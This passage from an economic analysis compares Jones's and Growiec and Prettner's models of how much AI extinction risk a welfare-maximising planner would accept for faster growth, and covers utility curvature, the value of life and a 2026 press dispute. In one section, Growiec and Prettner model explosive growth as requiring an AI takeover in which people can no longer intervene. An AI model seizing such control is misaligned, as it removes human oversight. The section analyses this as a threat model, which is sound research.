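| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI at 1% hazard | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | At 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | do not start |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4% | do not start |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2% | do not start |

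Under log utility, people must become 55 times as rich for v to rise from 6 to 10. For comparison, Jones notes that American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and that the United States is now around 50 times as rich as the least developed countries. With γ = 2, becoming 57 percent richer is enough.

At a hazard of 2 percent, the extinction risk from the first year of AI is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while growth adds only 10 percent. The equivalent loss would be larger in later years, so the planner never starts. This holds for every γ in the table because v is 6 today for each.

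Jones presents the log result's sensitivity to the hazard as one of the model's main lessons. The log planner runs the AI for 40 years at a hazard of 1 percent a year, but does not run it at all once the hazard reaches 1.67 percent, which is the 10 percent growth rate divided by 6. At 1.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for less than seven years and takes a total risk of 9.5 percent (own calculation). Nobody knows whether the hazard of a future AI would be 1 or 2 percent a year, and reasonable opinions differ by much more than that.

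The value of a life-year, v, matters almost as much. At a hazard of 1 percent, the log planner accepts a total risk of 42 percent if v is 4.5 today and 9.5 percent if it is 9 (own calculation). In the single gamble, the same change in v lowers the log planner's threshold only from 42 to 29 percent. The one-in-three figure thus depends on Jones's hypothetical hazard and his rounded value of v.

### Risk chosen and risk threshold

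The two models give similar percentages, 33 and 36 percent under log utility and 4 and 5 percent with γ = 2, but the percentages measure different things. In the single gamble, 36 percent is the risk at which the planner is indifferent between accepting and refusing. In the simpler model, 33 percent is the total risk the planner has chosen to run by the time it is best to stop, and at that point the planner is still better off than without AI.

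The gap between the two models appears if the planner in the simpler model must accept or reject the whole rise in consumption, along with its extinction risk, at once. Under log utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption increases yearly wellbeing from 6 to 10, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. With γ = 2, the planner would accept up to 5.7 percent for the 57 percent rise in consumption, compared with the 4.4 percent it chooses when the decision is not all-or-nothing (own calculation).

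Varying the growth rate makes the difference clearer. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the planner chooses the following total risks, with the number of years of AI in brackets (own calculation):

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 percent | 22% (25 years) | 3.1% (3.1 years) | 1.7% (1.7 years) |
| 10 percent | 33% (40 years) | 4.4% (4.5 years) | 2.4% (2.4 years) |
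| 17 percent | 48% (65 years) | 5.4% (5.6 years) | 2.9% (2.9 years) |
| 30 percent | 55% (80 years) | 4.8% (5.0 years) | 2.5% (2.6 years) |

Growth of 6 percent or less justifies no risk in this model, whereas in the single gamble a planner with log utility would accept a 12.5 percent risk for growth of just 4 percent. This model is much stricter because each further year of growth brings another year of danger.

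The log column follows a short formula. The years of AI multiplied by the yearly hazard, hT, come to

hT = 1 − 6h / g

and the total risk is 1 − e^(−hT). However fast growth becomes, hT stays below 1, so the chosen risk never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

With γ = 2, the chosen risk peaks at about 5.4 percent when growth is around 17 percent, and then falls. Faster growth raises the level of consumption at which the planner stops, but it also gets people to any given level sooner. Beyond 17 percent the second effect is larger, so the planner switches the AI off after fewer years of exposure. A fall in the chosen risk therefore does not mean that the planner has become more cautious or values AI less. The threshold in the single gamble never falls as growth rises, because faster growth always makes that gamble better.

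The total risk the planner accepts depends only on the ratio of growth to hazard, so halving the hazard has the same effect on that risk as doubling the growth rate. Under log utility, making AI safer can therefore increase the total risk. If safety work cuts the hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent a year while growth stays at 10 percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises from 33 to 50 percent. The log planner always finds a use for more growth, so it runs the safer AI for longer to get richer. With γ = 2, the same cut in the hazard raises the total risk only from 4.4 to 5.3 percent, and a hazard of 0.1 percent lowers it to 2.6 percent (own calculation).

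### Who would accept more risk

Jones points out that because v rises with consumption, poorer people would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, and richer people less willing. The size of this difference also depends on γ. The next table shows the threshold for 10 percent growth in the single gamble for people who consume half as much as the average American, the same amount, and twice as much (own calculation).

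| Consumption | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 38.8% | 10.0% |
| Average | 36.4% | 4.9% |
| Twice the average | 34.2% | 2.4% |

Under log utility, rich and poor Americans would mostly agree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, someone with half the average would accept about four times as much risk as someone with twice the average. In the simpler model, with γ = 2 and a 1 percent hazard, the richer person would not start the AI, while the poorer one would run it for more than 11 years.

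This is a problem for any single answer, because extinction would kill everyone, including those who did not want to take the risk. Jones's planner avoids the problem by treating everyone as an average American, although most people in the world are poorer. A planner who started from the world average would get higher thresholds.

It is hard to say how much higher, because the formulas stop making sense at low incomes. With γ = 2, utility is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,100 (own calculation). Negative utility in the model means that being alive is worse than being dead, but people in the poorest countries, who live on a small fraction of either amount, plainly do not see their lives that way. Jones also notes reasons why a year of life should not be worth less than the consumption it contains,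 but with γ = 2 the formula gives it a lower value when consumption is below about $11,400.

Under log utility, life is worth living at any consumption above about $100 a year. For people at one-fiftieth of American consumption, roughly the level of the least developed countries, the threshold for 10 percent growth is 56 percent (own calculation). That figure assumes the gains reach them, as they always do in the model, because everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

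### The 2026 dispute

These results attracted little notice outside economics and AI safety until Jones joined Anthropic. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* (2026) identifies his new employer as the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company. On 25 June 2026, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, responded to news of the move by posting the sentence about the one-in-three chance.

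The press took up the same passage. The Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru ran a news item titled *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ* ("Anthropic economist called the risk of humanity's disappearance 'optimal' for the sake of superintelligent AI"), which attributes the attention to a Financial Times article about Jones's research. Kovalenko (2026), in *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей*, retold a critical article from the technology site Futurism for the Ukrainian outlet Focus. She quoted the passage and concluded that Jones considers a 33 percent chance of human extinction acceptable because AI could bring an economic boom.

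The quotations are close to accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Jones's sentence begins "with log utility", and the same table gives 4 percent for γ = 2 and no use of AI at all if the hazard is 2 percent. Jones wrote that humanity "would face" a 1 percent yearly risk as part of an example with invented numbers, but in Kovalenko's Russian version, humanity will face it. Jones also does not endorse log utility. He describes models that use it as "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk" and finds it unappealing that, with infinite consumption, the planner in these models accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

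Jones's other statements are consistent with this. Stanford's business school reported in January 2026 that his modelling supports spending at least 1 percent of American GDP on reducing the risks of AI (Stanford GSB, 2026). He said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Still, the result the critics cite is Jones's own. He lists the one-in-three gamble first among the paper's insights and calls it "optimal". Log utility is a standard assumption that many economists would defend. A reader who thinks no sensible person would take such a gamble has a reason to reject log utility or the planner.

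One social media comment that Kovalenko quotes takes the second route, arguing that a poker player can follow the mathematics because good bets pay off over many hands, but humanity can go extinct only once. Economists would answer that the case for maximising expected wellbeing applies even to a single bet. However, that case requires a planner who is risk-neutral about total wellbeing, which is the contestable assumption noted earlier.

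An earlier discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, compares the threshold to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter". One commenter objects that the paper leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so overvalues options that risk it. If the objection is that the planner gives too little weight to future generations, it holds only under bounded utility. Under log utility, giving the future more weight raises the threshold. To lower it, the commenter would need another reason extinction is bad that the model leaves out, such as the loss of everything humanity has built.

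A separate concern is whether Jones can remain independent. In the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reported that Anthropic had also hired the economist Anton Korinek, and that Google had hired Alex Imas, co-author of the 4 to 5 percent growth estimate. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told her that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He did not name the companies. Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company is learning about the challenges of powerful AI.

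Jones also co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs. Anthropic told Tiku that he serves there as an independent expert. The conflict of interest is a fair reason to read his future work on AI risk with care. It matters less for the threshold paper, which he published in 2023 with nothing to disclose, and whose formulas anyone can recompute with a different γ.

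## Growth of 20 to 40 percent: why two models disagree a thousandfold

If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, a planner with γ = 2 would accept an extinction risk of up to 6.3 percent under Jones's assumptions. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the limit at 0.0012 percent for nearly the same case, more than 5,000 times lower. Under log utility the two models roughly agree, at 67 and 45 percent.

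The papers' slightly different growth and discount rates explain very little of the gap. Almost all of it comes from their different assumptions about how poor a person would have to be before life was no better than death.

### Who expects growth this fast

At 30 percent growth a year, consumption doubles every 2.3 years and reaches 400 times today's level after twenty years. Several people in the AI industry expect growth of this order, or at least well into double digits. Moll and Imas, who doubt these forecasts, list some of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which would be growth of 100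 percent a year if he means one doubling a year.

Amodei considers sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent plausible once AI speeds up science, according to *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a commentary on his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His reason is the kind of AI he expects, which the essay describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In January 2026, he thought such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. However, Moll and Imas point out that his own company's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario Anthropic labels "extreme".

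Economists' optimistic scenarios tend to have much lower growth than 20 to 40 percent. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by Tom Cunningham, includes a scenario by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek in which AI raises productivity by 18 percent over ten years and growth by one percentage point. Output then nearly doubles in twenty years, whereas at 30 percent growth it would double eight or nine times.

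The most careful case for explosive growth is older than these forecasts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. He starts from the long historical record. World growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Each tenfold increase took much less time than the one before, and a simple continuation of the pattern would bring 30 percent growth within decades. (The curve that best fits the data also reaches infinite output by 2047, which is a good reason not to take it literally.)

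Davidson explains the pattern as a feedback loop. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been steady since. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI systems.

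He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is also plausible. Every expert in the most recent long-run survey he could find was 90 percent confident that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But nobody had prompted them to think about AI, and they did not consider themselves specialists in such long forecasts.

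### Growiec and Prettner's model

Growiec and Prettner get similar growth rates from a model that divides production into hardware and software. Hardware is anything that performs physical actions, such as machines, computers and human muscle. Software is the information that directs those actions, and it comes from human thought or computer programs. Production needs both, so as long as some of the thinking requires people, the number of human brains limits output, however many machines there are.

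That limit disappears when programs can do all the thinking. Each new computer then adds to the hardware and runs more of the software, so output grows in proportion to the stock of computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year, and Growiec and Prettner expect the economy to approach that pace. They test rates from 5 to 40 percent. Without such AI, they assume growth of 1.75 percent a year.

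They assume that energy and other physical inputs never limit growth. They also start consumption at today's level in both futures, although building computers and robots so quickly would presumably require people to save more and consume less at first. Both simplifications make the fast-growth future look better than it would be.

The model is unusual in how it links growth to danger. Its list of tasks that production needs includes management, politics and military command. If people keep these tasks, slow human decisions hold back the rest of production. Growiec and Prettner conclude that truly explosive growth requires an AI takeover, meaning that AI makes the key decisions and people can no longer intervene. In Jones's model the planner accepts a risk along with a new technology, whereas here the fast growth comes from the planner giving up control.

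After a takeover, people survive and consumption grows at the new rate forever if the AI is aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with humanity flourishing in the long run. Otherwise, everyone dies immediately. The planner uses the same threshold formula as Jones to compare this gamble with a world in which no takeover happens.

The no-takeover world should have a higher growth rate than they assume, because in one of the futures they describe, powerful AI arrives, people stay in charge, and growth rises without exploding. If growth in the no-takeover world were 5 percent instead of 1.75 percent, the highest acceptable risk for 30 percent growth would fall from 45 to 40 percent with log utility, and from 0.28 to 0.17 percent with γ = 1.5 (own calculation).

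### The two sets of thresholds

Growiec and Prettner consider several discount rates and call 3 percent a year moderate. At that rate, these are the highest risks of immediate extinction their planner would accept:

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10 percent | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20 percent | 34.9% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
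| 30 percent | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40 percent | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

Their main case uses γ = 1.5 and 30 percent growth, which gives a headline threshold of 0.28 percent. One sentence in the April 2026 version of the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but the table and discussion both give 0.28 percent. The paper has since appeared in the journal *Economic Modelling*, according to Growiec's university page.

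Jones's published results jump from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption, but his formula also covers the rates in between. With v at 6 and his other baseline values, it gives (own calculation):

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 56.3% | 13.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 30 percent | 66.7% | 14.1% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| 40 percent | 73.1% | 14.7% | 6.5% | 2.4% |

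Both papers leave out γ below 1. At γ = 0.7, for example, 30 percent growth would make total welfare infinite even after discounting.

In both tables, whether AI brings 20 or 40 percent growth hardly matters to a planner with γ of 1.5 or more. In the Jones example with γ = 2, the welfare lost while climbing to the ceiling of wellbeing is 25 without AI, 4.5 with 20 percent growth and 2.4 with 40 percent growth, out of total welfare of almost 350. How long the fast growth lasts also matters little to this planner, as in the 10 percent case. If growth is 30 percent for only twenty years and then returns to 2 percent, the threshold with γ = 2 is still 6.3 percent, while the log threshold drops from 67 to 40 percent (own calculation).

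### Extinction later, and what to compare the threshold with

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that behaves well at first and causes extinction at a known later date. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, a planner with log utility would accept certain extinction in 42 years. With γ = 1.5, the planner would insist on at least 196 years before extinction.

The second answer is equivalent to the 0.28 percent threshold. A planner who discounts at 3 percent gives the world after year 196 only 0.28 percent of the weight of the whole future. Wellbeing in this case is so close to its ceiling that it barely changes over time, so losing everything after that date is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now. A planner who would refuse a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction therefore accepts the certain death of all humanity two centuries from now, more because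 of discounting than because of anything about AI.

Like Toby Ord's estimate, a public p(doom) needs adjusting before anyone can compare it with these thresholds. In the paper's decision tree, extinction happens only if AI capable of all human work arrives, it takes over, and its goals are wrong, either from the start or later. The planner's threshold applies once such an AI has arrived and taken over.

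The overall p(doom) can be much lower than the risk of extinction after a takeover. In one example from Growiec and Prettner, each of the four steps (arrival, takeover, wrong goals at the start, and wrong goals later) has a 50 percent chance. The overall p(doom) is 19 percent, but the chance that a takeover eventually ends in extinction is 75 percent. In another example, AI is certain to arrive and very likely to take over, but will probably be friendly. The overall figure is 15 percent, and the risk after a takeover is 19 percent (own calculation). Growiec and Prettner stress that the individual probabilities are illustrations and do not come from the well-known people whose overall estimates they match.

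### Finding the missing number

To see why the models disagree about bounded utility, it helps to know what consumption level Growiec and Prettner start from. They measure consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has zero value, and use this utility function:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), if γ is above 1

u(c) = ln c, if γ = 1

At c = 1 utility is zero, the same as being dead. The paper does not give a figure for c today, but its results reveal one. With log utility, the value of a life-year (v) is simply ln c, and the short threshold formula applies:

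δ* = (gAI − g0) / (gAI + 3 × ln c)

Growth rates are in percent, and the 3 is the discount rate. For AI growth of 5 percent, the published threshold is 8.72 percent. The numerator is 5 − 1.75, or 3.25, so the denominator must be about 37.3. That makes ln c about 10.76 and c about 47,000 (own calculation). The same starting value reproduces every number in the published table, including the columns for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

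People today therefore consume 47,000 times as much as someone whose life has no value. The number looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would mean that life has no value at one dollar a year.

How much this matters depends on γ. If R is today's consumption divided by consumption at the zero point, the value of a life-year is

v = ln R, if γ = 1

v = (R^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1), if γ is above 1

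With R at 47,000, a life-year is worth about 11 years of consumption under log utility, 430 years with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years with γ = 2 (own calculation). The two papers roughly agree in the log column because the logarithm of even a huge ratio is small. With γ = 2, v is about as large as the ratio itself.

People in Growiec and Prettner's model with γ = 2 already have 99.998 percent of the maximum wellbeing that consumption could give them, compared with six-sevenths, or 86 percent, in Jones's model. Faster growth can add only part of what is missing.

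### Would anyone value life that highly?

At Jones's average consumption of $40,000, these values of v make a year of life worth $430,000 under log utility, $17 million with γ = 1.5 and $1.9 billion with γ = 2. Over 40 remaining years, the log figure adds up to about $17 million, not far from the US government's $14.2 million for a whole life. With γ = 1.5, a single year is worth more than the government's figure.

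The higher values imply strange decisions about small risks. Suppose someone with a constant income faces a one-time, 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. With γ = 2 and Growiec and Prettner's zero point, this person would give up 82 percent of their consumption in every remaining year to avoid it. Someone who valued life this highly, at 47,000 years of consumption, would hardly ever get into a car. With γ = 1.5 and the same zero point, the sacrifice falls to 4.2 percent. Under Jones's calibration with γ = 2, it is 0.06 percent, or $24 a year (own calculation). Over forty years that comes to about $1,000, close to the $900 in the earlier transport example.

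One can now redo the case of 30 percent growth with different zero points. In the first three rows of the next table, baseline growth is 1.75 percent and the discount rate 3 percent, as in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In the last two, both are 2 percent, as in Jones's paper (own calculation, except the first row):

| Discount rate | Level of consumption at which utility is zero | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
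|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1/47,000 of today's | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 3% | 1/100 of today's | 64% | 6.2% | 0.54% |
| 3% | the level that makes v = 6 | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 1/47,000 of today's | 54% | 0.25% | 0.0009% |
| 2% | the level that makes v = 6 | 67% | 14% | 6.3% |

Setting v to 6 makes Growiec and Prettner's planner slightly less cautious than Jones's for γ = 1.5 and 2. Jones's planner becomes as cautious as theirs when the zero point is 1/47,000 of today's consumption. The discount rate and baseline growth change the results by a few percentage points under bounded utility, while the zero point changes them by a factor of several thousand when γ = 2.

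With v at 6 and γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction in 63 years instead of 196 (own calculation).

### The same test for Jones

Fixing v at 6 causes the problem at low incomes described earlier, where utility turns negative below $5,700 a year with γ = 2 and below $11,100 with γ = 3. Even with γ = 1.5, utility is negative below $2,500 (own calculation), which is about three times what people in the least developed countries consume, according to Jones's figures.

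The results for American history are equally odd. If consumption per person has grown at 2 percent a year, the average American's life first became worth living in the mid-1920s with γ = 2, and around 1960 with γ = 3 (own calculation). So γ = 3 implies that the average American of 1950 would have been better off dead, which is hard to believe.

If utility should be positive for everyone who consumes more than $400 a year, or just over a dollar a day, then R is 100. The formula linking v to R then gives a v of 18 with γ = 1.5, 99 with γ = 2 and 5,000 with γ = 3, all well above what Americans' own choices about risk imply. So with γ = 1.5 or higher, this utility function cannot give life a realistic value for Americans and also a positive value for the world's poor.

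Log utility does not have this problem. With v at 6, utility stays positive down to $400 a year for any γ up to about 1.1. But a planner with γ of 1.1 or less would accept a risk of at least 41 percent for 30 percent growth (own calculation). Someone who accepts both facts and keeps the formula ends up close to the log answer that Jones finds unappealing. They would also have to set aside the studies in which the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of about 2.

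### What each side can say

Growiec and Prettner describe the zero point as a subsistence minimum, below which a person dies, so no living person in their model is better off dead. This is sensible, because utility then reaches the value of death at the point where death occurs. But they set the minimum at a dollar a year, which nobody could survive on. A subsistence level of about $400 would match their description much better. The table shows that it would raise their thresholds from 0.28 to 6.2 percent with γ = 1.5, and from 0.0012 to 0.54 percent with γ = 2.

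They might also reply that choices about seat belts and dangerous jobs show how people value their own lives, which may be a poor guide to the value of humanity's survival. They cite research suggesting that evolution should have made people more averse to risks that strike everyone at once than to equal risks that strike individuals separately. This could justify a lower threshold than Jones's. But to lower the threshold from 7.8 percent to 0.0012 percent, the planner would have to count a death in an extinction as several thousand times as bad as an ordinary death. With γ = 1.5, the factor would be more than fifty (own calculation), which some people may accept.

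Growiec and Prettner conclude nearly the opposite about humanity's attitude to risk. They note that a few leaders of AI companies may make the decision, that these people are probably bolder than average, and that competition may push them to take more risk. Humanity as a whole could then be less averse to risk than the typical person, and they suggest interpreting the log case this way. But a planner who cares about everyone has no reason to adopt the risk preferences of the boldest people, even if Growiec and Prettner may well be right about who will decide.

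The consumption levels at which Jones's formula is implausible never enter his calculation, because his planner starts from average American consumption, which only rises from there. The threshold depends on how much better life today is than death, and on how fast the value of extra consumption falls above today's level. What the formula implies about someone on $3,000 a year matters only if the planner acts for that person too. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, value one year of life at 47,000 years of consumption, which affects every threshold they report for γ = 2. Jones's calibration is clearly better for a planner who represents Americans.

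Their main policy conclusion, that safety is worth vastly more spending than it gets now, holds on either calibration. For the log case with 30 percent growth, they calculate that people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption forever to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With v at 6, they would still give up 80 percent (own calculation). The 87.5 percent sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at that growth rate it sets people back only seven years.

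### A function that fits both facts

The conflict arises because a single γ governs the entire range from starvation to unimaginable wealth. Nothing requires that. One could use log utility below today's American average and γ = 2 above it:

u(c) = 6 + ln c, if c is at most 1

u(c) = 7 − 1/c, if c is above 1

The two pieces meet smoothly at c = 1, where both give a utility of 6 and the same value for an extra dollar. For the average American, a life-year is worth six years of consumption, and life is worth living for anyone who consumes more than about $100 a year. Joining the two formulas at the American average is artificial. Finding where the real bend is, or whether there is one, would require evidence on how γ changes with income.

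For the average American this function gives the same threshold as Jones's with γ = 2, which is 6.3 percent for 30 percent growth. For someone who consumes one-fiftieth as much, the threshold is 51 percent (own calculation), if their consumption also grows at 30 percent a year. At that rate, they would reach today's American living standard in 13 years, compared with almost two centuries at 2 percent growth.

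## Infinite consumption: the ceiling on acceptable risk

If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, a planner with γ = 2 would accept an extinction risk of at most 7.1 percent, only slightly more than the 6.3 percent the same planner would accept for 30 percent growth. A planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones calls this case a singularity. Growiec and Prettner point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that infinite output is physically impossible. The case is still useful as a ceiling, because no growth rate can justify more risk than infinite consumption would.

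### Deriving the ceiling

For γ above 1, welfare is ū/D, the value of living at maximum wellbeing forever, minus a shortfall for the years it takes to get there. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall, so welfare with AI is simply ū/D. The threshold is then the shortfall without AI divided by ū/D. Replacing ū with v + 1/(γ − 1) and rearranging gives

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g0/D)

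The first factor is the share of maximum wellbeing that people lack today. With γ = 2 and v = 6, it is one seventh. If the economy would never grow without AI, the ceiling would equal this factor, or 14.3 percent.

The second factor is the share of that gap that would remain, after discounting, if the planner refused AI. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually close the gap. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, this growth halves the discounted gap, so the ceiling is half of one seventh, or 7.1 percent.

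Jones reports the ceilings for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. The row for γ = 1.5 and the separate factors are own calculations.

| Curvature (γ) | Wellbeing people lack today | Part that remains without AI | Ceiling on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 94.3% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 50.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 33.3% | 2.6% |

The ceiling is lower if life is already worth more, because infinite consumption then adds proportionally less to its value. With γ = 2, the ceiling is 9.1 percent if v is 4.5 and 5 percent if v is 9. Under Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, which make a life-year worth hundreds of years of consumption at γ = 1.5, the ceiling is only 0.36 percent (own calculation).

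Patience also lowers the ceiling. When Jones reduces the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the ceiling drops to 3.1 percent for γ = 2 and 0.9 percent for γ = 3. The ceiling approaches zero as the discount rate does.

### How close finite growth comes

The next table shows how much of the ceiling each growth rate reaches (own calculation).

| Growth with AI | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
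|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 5 percent | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| 10 percent | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| 30 percent | 85% | 88% | 91% |

With γ = 2, increasing growth from 2.5 to 10 percent raises the acceptable risk almost sixfold, from 0.85 to 4.9 percent. Going from 10 to 30 percent adds 1.4 percentage points, and going from 30 percent to infinity adds less than one. For a planner with bounded utility, forecasters' disagreement over whether growth will be 2.5 or 10 percent therefore matters much more than their disagreement over whether it will be 10 or 30 percent.

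The result does not depend on infinite consumption either. If AI immediately made everyone ten times as rich and growth then stopped forever, the threshold with γ = 2 would be 5.8 percent. A hundredfold jump would raise it to 7.0 percent (own calculation).

A delay lowers the acceptable risk more than a finite limit on consumption does. Suppose the planner has to take the risk today, but growth stays at 2 percent for ten years before consumption becomes infinite. With γ = 2, the planner would then accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent, the same as for 10 percent growth that starts immediately. With a twenty-year delay, the maximum is 3.3 percent (own calculation).

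### Why log utility has no such limit

At γ = 1 (log utility), both factors in the formula equal 1, so the ceiling is 100 percent. Each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility. Any chance of surviving to enjoy it is therefore worth more than the finite welfare of a world without AI. The planner would accept a 99 percent risk today even if infinite consumption were a thousand years away, because infinite utility is still infinite after discounting.

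Finite growth justifies much less risk. For log utility to justify a 90 percent risk, consumption would have to grow at 128 percent a year forever, doubling about every six and a half months. If consumption instead jumped once and then stopped growing, it would have to become about 6 × 10²⁷ times as high (own calculation). So the most extreme results under log utility also depend on assuming infinite consumption, or something close to it.

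When γ is below 1, even modest growth can make total welfare infinite. Each doubling of consumption then adds more wellbeing than the last, and in the long run wellbeing grows at a rate of (1 − γ) × gAI. If that is at least as high as the discount rate, each later year counts for as much as the one before or more, and the sum never settles. The condition is

D ≤ (1 − γ) × gAI

With γ = 0.7 and D at 2 percent, welfare becomes infinite once growth reaches 6.7 percent. The highest extinction risk the planner accepts is 54 percent at 5 percent growth, 79 percent at 6 percent, and 100 percent at 6.7 percent or more (own calculation). A small difference in the assumed growth rate can therefore determine whether the planner accepts nearly certain extinction.

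Growiec and Prettner include γ = 0.7 in their full results. At their 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts a 40 percent risk for 5 percent growth. For growth of 10 percent or more, the planner adopts AI at any risk below 100 percent, which the table marks as "TAI", for transformative AI. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, welfare is infinite even without AI, so they mark the comparison "not defined". If AI is instead certain to cause extinction at some known date, the planner with this lower discount rate always refuses it, since welfare without it is infinite. These answers are better read as signs that the method has broken down than as advice.

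### Evidence on γ from individual behaviour

Jones finds the 100 percent ceiling "unappealing" and notes that much of economics concentrates on γ above 1. The ceiling's implausibility is a fair reason to doubt that γ is 1 or lower, but it is not a measurement of γ, and existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

One way to estimate γ is to look at how people respond to higher wages. If extra consumption quickly lost its value, workers would use a permanent raise to take much more time off. In the simplest case, where wages are the only income, a raise makes people work less if and only if γ is above 1. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty 2006) applies this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates and finds an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. People may also spend more because they work more, and the largest plausible allowance for this raises the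 average to 0.97. A γ above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply after a raise than any of the studies found.

Growiec and Prettner cite Chetty to support their preferred γ of 1.5. That value is within Chetty's range, but his average is below 1 and almost identical to the 0.7 they treat as low.

The ceiling depends on whether γ represents dislike of risk or a preference for steady consumption. The meta-analysis by Elminejad and colleagues found a mean risk aversion of 1 in economics, which corresponds to log utility and a ceiling of 100 percent. However, the working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022), warns against using that mean to justify log utility for a question about the whole economy. An earlier review by Havranek found that people are fairly reluctant to shift consumption between years, which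 in a function like Jones's corresponds to a γ of about 3 and a ceiling of 2.6 percent.

Elminejad and colleagues also found that economists who simply choose a value of γ for their models most often choose 10, far above most estimates in economics. At γ = 10, the ceiling on acceptable risk would be 0.18 percent (own calculation).

Evidence from the value of life supports γ = 2 less than the studies Hall and Jones cite suggest. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) reports that meta-analyses find the value of a statistical life rises by 0.7 to 1.5 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Jones's formula predicts a rise of γ + 1/v percent, so with v at 6 these figures imply a γ of roughly 0.5 to 1.3. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* mentions another estimate of 0.5 to 0.6 percent, which would put γ at 0.3 to 0.4 (own calculation).

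| Type of evidence | γ | Ceiling (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 0.71 to 0.97 | 100% |
| Value of life and income | 0.5 to 1.3 | 100% to 27% |
| Attitudes to risk, economics studies | 1 | 100% |
| Attitudes to risk, finance studies | 2 to 7 | 7.1% to 0.4% |
| Shifting consumption between years | 3 | 2.6% |

This evidence does not establish that utility is bounded. It also comes from people at existing living standards, whereas the ceiling depends on utility at far higher levels of consumption.

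To see how much this matters, suppose utility is logarithmic up to some multiple of today's American consumption, and γ is 2 above it. This is the two-part function from the previous section, with the bend in a different place. The ceiling then depends on where the bend is (own calculation):

| Log utility holds up to | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Today's consumption | 7.1% |
| 10 times today's | 25% |
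| 50 times today's | 36% |
| 500 times today's | 47% |
| Any level | 100% |

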